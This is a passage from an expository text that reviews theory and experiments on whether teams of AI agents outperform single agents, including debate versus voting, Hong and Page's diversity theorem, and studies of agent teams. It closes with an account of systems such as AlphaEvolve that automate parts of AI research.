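Voters need not communicate, but most proposed AI networks would exchange messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a condition under which those messages add no evidence. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $X_0$ the evidence that every member has, and $X_1, \dots, X_K$ the members' private evidence. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one thing reveals about another. If

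$$I(Y; X_1,\dots,X_K \mid X_0) = 0$$

then the private evidence reveals nothing about the answer beyond what everyone already has. Each message depends only on the sender's evidence, on earlier messages and on chance. Processing evidence can't create information about the answer that the evidence didn't contain, so the full record of the discussion reveals nothing new either. An ideal reasoner with the shared evidence would do equally well without the discussion.

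Real systems aren't ideal reasoners, so a message can help them even when it adds no evidence. Suppose every member of a group has to factor 8,051. The number itself determines the answer, but if one member finds that 83 divides it and tells the others, they can finish with a single division ($8{,}051 = 83 \times 97$). They can also split the possible factors among themselves so that nobody repeats another's work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi accepts that communication can help in this way, as one use of extra computation. Experiments are needed to tell whether it is a better use than letting one system think for longer.

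The condition also assumes that nobody gets new evidence during the discussion. A member who runs a program or looks something up can add facts that the group didn't have. Members trained on different data may also know different things relevant to the same question. Specialists therefore have more to tell one another than identical copies with identical instructions.

Members of a group can each hold evidence that is useless alone but settles a question when combined. Suppose three members each toss a coin in secret and write down 1 for heads or 0 for tails. The group must say whether the number of 1s is odd or even, which is called the parity of the bits. If the bits are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is even. A member who learned one other bit would still have only a 50–50 chance of answering correctly, because the third bit is equally likely to make the total odd or even. All three bits together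 give the answer. Each member alone therefore has no information about the answer, while the group has one full bit, which makes this a clear case of superadditivity.

The members of this group have to share their evidence rather than their conclusions. Voting would not help, because each member can only guess, and a majority of three guesses is still right half the time. A network whose agents exchange only short verdicts would fail on such problems even if each agent reasoned perfectly.

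Discussion can also spread errors. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's models, each round of discussion corrects a fraction $a$ of the members who are wrong and misleads a fraction $b$ of those who are right. The share who are right then moves towards

$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Suppose discussion corrects 30 per cent of the wrong members and misleads 10 per cent of the right ones, so $p^*$ is 0.75. A group that starts with 60 per cent right rises to 66 per cent after one round. One that starts at 80 per cent falls to 78, although a wrong member is three times as likely to change its mind as a right one. In this model, then, the same kind of discussion can help a weak group and harm a strong one. The model keeps $a$ and $b$ constant, whereas in practice they probably depend on how many members already agree.

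### Hong and Page's case for diversity

The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page made a stronger claim about differences between members. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they found that a team chosen at random from a large pool can beat a team of the pool's best individuals.

Their evidence came mainly from a simulation. The problem is a ring of 2,000 points with random heights, where a higher point is a better solution. Each solver has three step lengths. A solver with lengths 4, 12 and 5 looks 4 points ahead and moves there if that point is higher, then does the same with 12 and 5, and repeats the cycle until none of the steps leads higher. Members of a team take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, until nobody can improve the solution.

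In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the experiment with step lengths from 1 to 12 and teams of nine. On a scale from 1 to 100, the random teams reached an average height of 94.82 over 1,000 landscapes, and the teams of top individuals reached 92.53. The random team won 97.6 per cent of the time.

The team of the best individuals loses to a random team because its members are so alike. On one landscape, the top nine solvers used only five of the twelve step lengths between them, and all nine used both 4 and 12. When one of them got stuck, the others usually had few new steps to try. A random team of nine would have about eleven of the twelve lengths, so it would more often find a way up.

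Hong and Page also offered a theorem. In Page's plain-language version, it has four conditions:

1. The problem is hard enough that no solver always finds the best solution.
2. Every solver has some relevant skill, so it gets stuck in only a limited number of places.
3. For any solution except the best, some solver in the pool can find an improvement.
4. The pool is large, and the teams are not too small.

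Under these conditions, a random team will almost always beat a team of the best individuals.

### Thompson's critique

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was incorrect as stated and trivial once corrected. Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, illustrates the proof with six kinds of solver, one for each face of a die:

1. Roll the die 50 times to choose team A. It will almost certainly contain all six kinds.
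2. Roll it 10,000 times to create a pool, and choose the best 50 solvers as team B. The best kind will almost certainly have come up more than 50 times, so team B consists of 50 identical copies.
3. By assumption, all six kinds together always reach the best solution, whereas the best kind alone does not. Copies of one solver all get stuck in the same place, so team A wins.

A team with every available method will unsurprisingly beat 50 copies of one method. The theorem also doesn't apply to choosing a few different people from a list of applicants, because its proof relies on an unlimited supply of clones. In a reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Daniel Kuehn calls Thompson's mathematical objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, and thinks she misunderstood how social scientists use mathematics. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends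 her critique. It changes the assumptions to make what it describes as a fairer comparison, and derives a theorem that ability trumps diversity.

The error Thompson found is easy to repair. If two solutions can be equally good, a solver might move from one to the other without improving anything, and the group could get stuck. Adding a rule for ties prevents this. The charge of triviality is harder to answer, because the third condition assumes that the pool already contains a way past every obstacle, which is most of the conclusion.

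The clones are less of a problem for software, because developers can choose between fifty copies of their best model and a mixture of different ones. The theorem correctly identifies diversity as what the copies lack. But it gives no reason to think that a mixture of specialised systems could reach superintelligence. That would require the specialists to meet the third condition on problems that people can't solve, and whether they could is disputed.

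Thompson also objected that the random teams in the simulation benefited from randomness, which often improves algorithms, rather than from diversity. When she built teams that scored as high as possible on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, they did worse than a typical random team. However, that measure counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they contain the same step lengths. Grim and colleagues instead built teams that covered as many step lengths as possible, and these clearly beat the random ones. This supports Hong and Page's explanation, provided that diversity means the range of methods a team covers.

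She also pointed out that a program could solve the problem perfectly by checking all 2,000 points. The simulated solvers can't do this, but only because Hong and Page restricted each of them to three steps. A similar objection applies to groups of AI systems if a single general system could use all the specialists' methods.

### When expertise carries over

In a random landscape, nothing learned about one problem helps with another. Grim and colleagues found that the top solvers on one landscape were no more likely than others to do well on the next, so they are better described as the luckiest solvers than the most able. Real experts, by contrast, can apply what they know to new problems of the same kind.

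To model this, they made landscapes smoother by setting random heights only at intervals and joining them with straight slopes, so nearby solutions had similar values. Some step lengths then worked well on most landscapes. For example, a step of 1 is good for climbing a slope, and a step of 12 for crossing a valley. Once the random heights were more than about four points apart on average, the teams of top individuals won. Their advantage was small but consistent (0.760 to 0.756 in one case).

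With random heights about eight points apart, random teams regained the lead when the solvers had more step lengths to choose from, up to 24. Grim and colleagues also found that having all the members search at the same time, instead of in a relay, particularly favoured teams with both top performers and random members.

These results give no general rule for choosing between ability and diversity. Reijula and Kuorikoski go further in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*. They replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that the models can't provide reliable evidence about when diversity beats ability. The safest lesson is that a new member helps when it has a useful method that the others lack, which neither high individual ability nor being different guarantees.

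### Whether human groups have a general ability

Experiments on people address a different question, whether a group that is good at one kind of task tends to be good at others. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. In the first of their two studies, one factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, similar to the general intelligence factor found in tests of individuals.

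This factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). It correlated somewhat more strongly with how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower.

Later work disputed both the factor and its causes. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) re-analysed data from several studies and found weak support for a general factor. They argued that a few groups making little effort on every task could create the appearance of one. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people, in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021), including Woolley, combined 22 samples with more than 5,000 people. They again found a general factor and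 reported that how a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill did.

The larger sample makes the factor more credible, but its explanation remains unsettled. The factor compares groups only with other groups. It could appear even if every group did worse than its best member, so it is not evidence of strong synergy.

### When many agents beat one on the same budget

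The examples so far leave open whether it is better to give a fixed amount of computing power to one agent or spread it over many. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, derive a condition under which spreading it is better. They call this case budgeted synergy, which is strong synergy when the group and the single agent use the same total compute.

Their model covers yes-or-no questions on which each agent does only slightly better than chance. An agent's edge is $\mu = 2p - 1$, where $p$ is its chance of being right, so an agent that is right 52.5 per cent of the time has an edge of 0.05. If one agent gets $x$ times the computing power, its edge grows by a factor of $x^{\beta}$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in Bertalanič and Fortuna's formula.)

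The many agents form a tree. Groups of $b$ agents vote, each group's majority verdict goes up to the next layer, and the verdicts are votes in their turn. One layer multiplies a small edge by

$$\alpha = \gamma\,[\rho + (1-\rho)\,g_b]$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between votes and $g_b$ is the gain from an independent majority vote, which is 1.875 for groups of five. The factor $\gamma$ measures how reliably votes arrive. It is 1 if the next layer reads them all correctly, and 0.9 if it misreads 5 per cent.

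If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, each layer weakens the signal, and a deep enough tree does no better than tossing a coin. If $\alpha$ is above 1, a tree of $N$ agents multiplies the edge by about $N^s$, where

$$s = \frac{\log \alpha}{\log b}$$

Spreading the budget can then beat concentrating it if $s > \beta$. For groups of five, the formulas give:

| Votes misread | Correlation | Gain per layer ($\alpha$) | Many agents can win if |
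|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.88 | $\beta$ is below 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 1.61 | $\beta$ is below 0.30 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.29 | $\beta$ is below 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.86 | Never in a deep tree |

In the second case, 25 agents that are each right 52.5 per cent of the time reach about 56.5 per cent. One agent with 25 times the computing power would reach about 54.8 per cent if $\beta$ were 0.2, and 59 per cent if it were 0.4. These figures leave out the resources that messages use, which the full model includes. The agents have to be strong enough to justify using those resources. For example, if $s$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the best design devotes twice as much to each agent's own work as to its communication.

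However large the voting groups are, $s$ can't exceed one half. So if quadrupling a single agent's computing power at least doubles its edge, growing a tree of voters can't do better than that. The gains also level off once the edge is no longer small, because an edge of 1 means always being right. If any votes are misread, the edge levels off below 1.

A tree isn't always the best arrangement. If one agent can read all the others' messages, Liu and colleagues prove that an ideal reader of the full set does at least as well as any tree, because summaries can lose information but not add it. Trees become useful when the messages no longer fit within what one agent can read. An agent that can read 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), for example, has room for 100 messages of 1,000 tokens each. A chain, in which each agent only passes on what it received, is worse than a tree. With $\gamma$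 at 0.9, ten steps leave only 35 per cent of the original edge.

Liu and colleagues tested the predicted threshold only in simulations built on their own assumptions, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show that it fits real agents. Their limit of one half applies only to majority votes on a single yes-or-no question. It doesn't apply to the three specialists in the earlier example, who do different parts of a task. The specialists' advantage over one agent is greatest when extra computing power can't give that agent the skills it lacks.

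## What experiments with teams of AI agents have found

In theory, a team beats its best member when the members contribute different things and lose little by working together. Experiments with language-model agents can show how often real teams meet these conditions. Most of these experiments use several copies of one general model, so they test teamwork more directly than specialisation.

### One agent against four kinds of team

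Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent: the agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator divides the task, checks the results and combines them.
- Decentralised: the agents debate in rounds until they settle on an answer.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message one another.

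The researchers, mostly at Google, ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. The revised version of the study covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one benchmark and one of the five arrangements. The agents in a team were normally copies of one model with different instructions. All configurations used the same tools and task prompts. Kim and colleagues let the single agent reason for more rounds so that every system had a similar compute budget, about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The number of turns still differed, at about 28 per task for a centralised team and about 7 for a single agent.

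| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Crafting in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The last two columns give the change relative to the single agent. In financial analysis, for example, centralised teams raised the score from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, an increase of 80.8 per cent. Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2 per cent) and office tasks (+5.6 per cent). Gains and losses almost cancelled out over all benchmarks and kinds of team, with an average change of −0.3 per cent.

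Financial analysis and crafting probably came out so differently because financial questions are easier to divide, judging by the logs. One agent can study a company's filings while a second reads the news and a third assesses the effect on operations. A single agent went through these sources one after another and covered them less thoroughly. Crafting a stone wall in *Minecraft* requires looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall, in that order. One centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although the recipe takes a single lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. Their messages used up tokens that the agents needed for reasoning. Kim and colleagues rated the two benchmarks almost equally complex (0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1), so whether the work can be divided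 seems to matter more than how complex it is.

### The 45 per cent threshold

Kim and colleagues also estimate that adding agents starts to reduce performance once a single agent can solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. They argue that above this level, the possible improvement is too small to make up for the burden of coordination. The threshold matched the results in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software repair and command-line tasks. If the threshold holds generally, the advantage of a team is temporary, because single agents will exceed it on more kinds of task with each new generation of models.

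The evidence for a precise threshold is weaker than that match suggests. Kim and colleagues calculate the threshold from two coefficients in a statistical model. The first, the basic effect of adding agents, is indistinguishable from zero. The second measures how that effect changes with the single agent's score, and it is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. The clearest remaining effect is that tasks which are easy for one agent are also easier for teams, which does not show when to use a team. Office tasks are also a counterexample to the threshold, because decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9 per cent.

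The statistical model predicts scores only modestly well, explaining about 37 per cent of the variation among configurations held back from the fitting. A simpler version, which used only the AI model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36 per cent, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. The full model was better at ranking the five arrangements. It picked the best one for 87 per cent of the held-out configurations, against 20 per cent for random choice. But it had been fitted to other results from the same benchmarks, and it predicted scores on an unfamiliar benchmark much less accurately.

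### How errors spread

The study's most quoted figures are for what Kim and colleagues call error amplification, measured on a scale where a single agent counts as 1. It was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. Centralised teams did best because the orchestrator could catch mistakes before they reached the final answer.

Kim and colleagues estimated these numbers from the logs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures created. In the final results, independent teams failed 63 per cent of the tasks and a single agent failed about 53 per cent, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. Once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination, error amplification had no significant effect of its own.

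Checking did reduce some kinds of mistake. Single agents left out a relevant fact in roughly 16 to 25 per cent of cases, and centralised teams did so in 8.3 per cent. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4 per cent compared with 1.8 per cent for centralised teams. An orchestrator that checks work therefore seems useful, but adding communication channels can undo some of the benefit.

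The independent teams were also weaker than they needed to be because their final step joined the agents' outputs without a vote. Their poor results are therefore no evidence against asking several agents and choosing the most common answer.

### What remains at equal resources

A vote of this kind needs no communication, and it explains many of the gains that researchers have credited to teamwork. Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Yixuan Li (2025) compared the two on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, who reanalysed their figures, the average accuracies were:

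| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run of one model | 67.0% |
| Debate among five agents | 71.5% |
| Vote over five separate answers | 74.7% |

Debate among five agents scored 4.5 points higher than one run, but a vote on the answers the agents gave before the debate would have scored about 3 points higher than the debate did. The benefit came from having five answers, and discussion reduced it.

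The vote also used fewer resources. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for how many separate attempts a single agent could make with the tokens that a debate uses. If $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds and read one another's latest messages, the number is

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

where $r$ is the output's share of all the tokens in one attempt. The first term counts the agents' own answers. The second counts the reading, since in every round after the first each agent reads messages from the $K-1$ others. With five agents, three rounds and $r = 0.5$, the debate costs as much as 35 separate attempts. If the agents reread all the messages from every earlier round, the figure is about 52. Comparing such a debate with a single attempt says little about whether the agents gained anything from talking.

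Besides tokens, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts reasoning tokens, money, time, the number of samples and the use of outside tools as resources, and proposes a rule for comparisons. Under this rule, a team can claim a gain from communication only if it beats a single system that had at least as much of the resource in question. A gain is ruled out if a single system did as well as the team with no more of that resource.

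He applied this rule to nine published studies covering 516 team configurations. In 123 comparisons, a team beat one attempt by a single model. In 53 of these, the team no longer had the lead when the single model could make several attempts and vote. Overall, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than the stronger baselines and did not beat them in 74 per cent of comparisons.

These averages come from a preprint by one author and don't represent the whole field. Six of the nine studies were already sceptical audits, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Many of the 53 leads that disappeared were small enough to have been due to chance. The preprint is better evidence that weak baselines exaggerate the value of teams than that teams are generally worse.

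Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela (2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that require several linked steps of reasoning, holding thinking tokens equal. In the audit's extract of 96 comparisons, the team was ahead in 32, and the single agent led by an average of 0.7 points. Half of these comparisons involved an arrangement that refined its answer step by step in a single context, which is arguably not a team. Without them, the teams led by an average of 0.2 points. The results are best read as a tie, which still favours the single agent in practice because it is simpler to build.

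Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment gave a similar result. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, debated 250 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds and got 56.7 per cent right, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 separate answers got 58.1 per cent right, using about 14,000. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but a large advantage for debate is unlikely. After debating, the agents all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five separate answers, so their agreement was a poor guide to whether they were right.

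### Thirty agents worth two

The effective size of a group explains why debate adds so little. It is the number of independent members that would provide as much evidence as the whole group does. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured it from the variety of final answers in teams of up to 30 agents, mostly copies of small open models. A team of 30 counts as one agent if all its members give the same answer, and as two if they split evenly between two answers.

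The agents first answered separately, then revised their answers twice, each time after seeing all the others' answers. By the end, 30 copies of one model counted as about 1.2 agents on hard multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on arithmetic problems. When each agent saw only its own earlier answer, 30 agents counted as about 6 on the arithmetic problems. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies mostly agreed from the start, so communication could do little to make their answers less varied.

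Agents that all know the right answer also count as one, so agreement isn't always a fault. In one test, a team using a stronger model, which was right 87 per cent of the time alone, had an effective team size of almost exactly 1. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore also measured whether agents were right and wrong on the same questions. By that measure, too, the effective size stopped growing as they added agents, even where agents gave different wrong answers.

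Researchers tested what the agents gained from one another by giving some of them a placebo, which was answers to unrelated questions in place of their teammates' answers. These agents' answers varied by almost the same amount as those of agents that reread only their own work. On the arithmetic problems, where the model started at about 10 per cent accuracy, rereading its own answer raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points and debate raised it by 16.4. An agent could therefore get most of the improvement that looks like learning from teammates by trying again on its own.

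Teams that combined models from three families were more varied, but not by much. Their maximum effective size rose from 1.8 to 2.9 on the arithmetic problems and from 1.2 to 1.9 on the multiple-choice questions. More variety doesn't guarantee more accuracy. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined two small models, their errors overlapped less, but the vote improved by only 0.3 points. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixtures of stronger and weaker models on web research. Centralised mixtures scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the strong model, while decentralised mixtures scored about 2 points higher.

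The models in these mixtures differed in strength or training, but nobody had chosen them to make up for one another's weaknesses, so they are a poor substitute for the specialists that Drexler or Tomašev and colleagues have in mind. They still show that a team of different models doesn't automatically have complementary skills.

### When one member knows best

Even a team whose members differ has to recognise who is right. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) formed teams of four models with different strengths and gave them 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The models answered alone, shared their answers, discussed them for four rounds and then voted. No model had a special role or the authority to decide.

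| Benchmark | Average member | Best member | Team | Team told who the expert is | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 77.3% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 67.3% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 17.6% | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
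| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 51.0% | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

The ordinary teams beat their average member on every benchmark but never beat their best member, so they achieved weak synergy but not strong synergy. On four of the benchmarks, they came within about two points of the best member, which is effectively a tie on 100 questions. They did clearly worse than the best member only in mathematics.

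Pappu and colleagues report much larger shortfalls, of 6.3 to 41.1 per cent. They measure these against the score in the last column, which the team would get if it always followed a member that had the right answer. That is a very high standard, because on multiple-choice questions one of four members may be right by luck. If four models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 68 per cent of the time.

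In the fifth column, the teams that knew who the expert was did better than their best member on four benchmarks. The researchers chose the expert separately for each question, and chose a member who had answered correctly whenever there was one. A real team would not have this information, so the result is not good evidence of strong synergy. It does show how much a team could gain from an orchestrator that could tell which member to trust, although building one may be as hard as answering the questions.

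Exercises from research on human groups gave the clearest evidence that teams waste expertise. In one, the team imagines it has crashed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by their value for survival. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the information behind NASA's official ranking. They measured error as the sum of the items' distances from their correct positions. The expert alone had an average error of about 15, while its team had an error of about 25, whether or not the other members knew who the expert was. A team of four experts had an error of about 16, so discussion itself did little harm, and the damage came from combining one informed member with three uninformed ones.

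The discussion transcripts suggest how this happened. In one, the agents disagreed about where to rank a portable heater. The expert explained that the crew was on the sunlit side of the Moon and that their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent agreed that these points were valid but proposed a compromise that moved the heater up anyway. Teams that compromised more made larger errors on the Moon exercise (a correlation of 0.55), while those that deferred more to the expert made smaller ones (−0.44). These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors, but they fit the comparison with the team of four experts.

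Even strong instructions to follow the expert did not solve the problem. An automated search for better instructions ended up telling agents to copy the expert exactly, which left little purpose for discussion. The team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's 13.6. Larger teams also did worse relative to their expert, because more members diluted its influence. The same dilution limited the harm when one member tried to sabotage the team, and performance barely fell.

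Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them compromise, but they didn't compare trained models with untrained ones. The Moon exercise also used small models from 2024. More importantly, all these teams consisted of equals. In Drexler's system, a router would send a question about proteins to the protein service instead of having all the services vote on it. The experiments are strong evidence against having specialists settle disagreements by discussion, but weaker evidence against a network that assigns each task to one specialist.

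### Evidence that no member can use alone

Teams should have their greatest advantage when each member holds part of the evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a task based on the hidden profile, an exercise in which the facts every member knows point to the wrong answer. Five agents had to choose the best of four candidates. They all knew the same four facts favouring a decoy, and each also knew two of six further facts favouring the right candidate. If they pooled the facts, the right answer was clear.

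| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Votes among agents that could not communicate, with about as many tokens as the debate | 1.0% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Debate with messages taken from other questions | 24.8% |
| Random choice | 25.0% |
| One agent with all the facts | 92.5% |

Debate did far better than the votes, as the theory predicts when members have different evidence. But it did worse than choosing at random, and worse than a debate in which the messages came from unrelated questions. Those messages probably helped by distracting the agents from the decoy, which most of them had already agreed on. The agents mentioned all their private facts on only 6 per cent of questions.

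One agent with all the facts was right far more often than the team and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. The model could therefore reason well enough to find the answer, but the agents in the team failed to share what they knew. The task was artificial and the model was small, and larger models may share facts more reliably. Still, the same failure could also affect a network of specialists, because specialists are useful when each knows something the others don't. A single system that can hold all the relevant facts avoids this problem. Teams are more likely to be useful when there is too much material for one agent to read.

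### Speed, conflicts and cost

A team that is no more accurate than one agent might still finish sooner. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) compared agent teams with networks of computers that share a job. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, giving one to five copies of the same model programming projects with 20 parts each. In some projects nearly all the parts were independent, and in others most had to be done in order.

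Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster such work can go. If a fraction $p$ of the work can run in parallel, $s$ workers can speed it up by at most

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With five agents, the speedup limit is about 3.6 times when $p$ is 0.9, 1.7 times when it is 0.5 and 1.2 times when it is 0.2. The actual teams also sped up more on more parallel projects, but on the most parallel ones they mostly fell short of the limit.

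Teams worked faster when the researchers assigned the parts in advance than when the agents chose their own. The median team with assigned parts was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, while the median self-organised team was slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote finished work and started on parts before the code they depended on existed. Self-organised teams failed a median of 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 for teams with assigned parts. The one benefit of self-organisation was that a fast agent could take over work when another was slow.

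The preassigned teams had an advantage because the researchers had designed the projects and knew which parts depended on which. A real orchestrator would have to work this out and might get it wrong. In the most sequential projects, where little work could be done in parallel, preassigned teams used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

These experiments measure how quickly a team does work that one agent can already do. Speed could matter a great deal for AI research, where many experiments can run at the same time, but none of the results shows a team completing a project that a single agent could not.

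### Teams that do real research

The most favourable evidence comes from teams that companies and laboratories have built for their own work. Anthropic described one in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025). A lead agent plans the research and starts several others, which search different sources in parallel. Each has its own context window (the limited amount of text a model can process at once) and returns only its findings to the lead agent, which then decides whether to search further or write the report.

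A team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the other agents, did 90.2 per cent better than Claude Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test of research questions. One task was to find the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent worked through them one at a time and failed.

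The members of this team were general models from one family, specialised only by the leader's instructions. The single agent was a sensible baseline, since it used the stronger of the two models, but the team and the single agent did not use equal amounts of compute. Anthropic reported that its research teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents about 4 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the differences in performance.

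The gain is still real. A single agent can't simply read four times as much, because its context window fills up, so dividing the reading is a practical way to apply more computing power to a question. A fairer test would also let the single agent make several attempts and combine the best of them. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, which used similar reasoning budgets, the best kind of team gained 9.2 per cent on web research. The tests and models differed, but the contrast suggests that much of Anthropic's 90 per cent gain came from the larger budget.

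The Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, comes closer to the cooperative route. One copy of a language model played a lead scientist, and other copies played specialists such as an immunologist and a computational biologist. With some guidance from a human researcher, they held meetings to plan how to design nanobodies (small proteins related to antibodies) against new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Their method combined several specialised programs, including a version of AlphaFold, and some of the designs looked promising in laboratory tests.

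The specialist programs supplied abilities that the language model lacked, and the language model determined how to use them together. This real cooperation between systems with different skills produced something new. But the conversation among copies of the model was only one part of the system, and the laboratory tests evaluated only the nanobodies, so they could not show whether that conversation helped. A single agent could have called the same programs. The result therefore supports combining a general model with specialised tools more strongly than it supports dividing the reasoning among many agents.

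## Whether specialised AI designers can close the loop of AI research

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires a machine to surpass people at only one activity, designing AI systems. That activity involves several jobs, and different AI systems have taken over parts of different jobs. The loop would close if AI systems did all of these jobs, so that each generation of AI produced the next without people.

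| Stage | System | Size of its contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | No specialised system | People still set the priorities |
| Designing architectures | Neural architecture search | An image classifier with 0.09 percentage points less error |
| Writing training code | General coding agents | Over 80% of all the code Anthropic merged in May 2026 |
| Optimising low-level programs | AlphaEvolve | A program that runs 23% faster and shortens training by 1% |
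| Designing chips | AlphaChip | Wiring up to 6.2% shorter than in human layouts |
| Running experiments | General coding agents | All the engineering in two independent case studies |
| Judging results | Automatic tests and proof checkers | Full automation, but only where a computer can check the result |

Most of these figures come from the systems' developers. They also measure different things, so they don't add up to a total.

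### Architecture search and chip placement

A neural network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections. In 2017 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google presented a network that proposed architectures for other networks. Their system trained each proposed network and used its accuracy as a reward, so the first network learned to propose better architectures. The system tried 12,800 architectures on 800 graphics processors. The best had an error rate of 3.65 per cent on a standard set of small pictures, slightly lower than that of the best comparable human design.

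People had chosen the building blocks that the system could combine, and this choice mattered a great deal. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking architectures at random did at least as well as a leading search method on two standard benchmarks. Architecture search could refine a family of designs, but human researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

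Results in chip placement are more disputed. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a system trained by reinforcement learning could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. Google used the system, later named AlphaChip, for several generations of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips on which it trains its AI models. But researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method in 2023 and found that older optimisation methods and a commercial tool usually did better. Google's team replied that the reproduction had skipped the system's training on earlier chips and used far less computing power.

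Google's use of the layouts shows that they were good enough to manufacture, but not that reinforcement learning beat other automated methods given equal resources, which is what the critics disputed.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has contributed to more of these stages than either of the earlier systems. It uses a language model to propose programs and automatic tests to select them. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the system's white paper, describe the process:

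1. A person writes a scoring program and a first solution, which can be crude, and marks the parts of the code that AlphaEvolve may change.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database, along with several others for inspiration, and puts them and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes edits, each consisting of a passage to find and a passage to put in its place.
4. The scoring program runs the edited version. Easy tests can come first, so that bad programs never reach the expensive ones.
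5. The database stores the new program with its scores. It keeps a variety of good programs, because the best one so far may lead nowhere.

The first version of AlphaEvolve used two of Google's general models, Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many ideas and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code and needs thousands of proposals, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, could change only 10 to 20 lines and needed millions.

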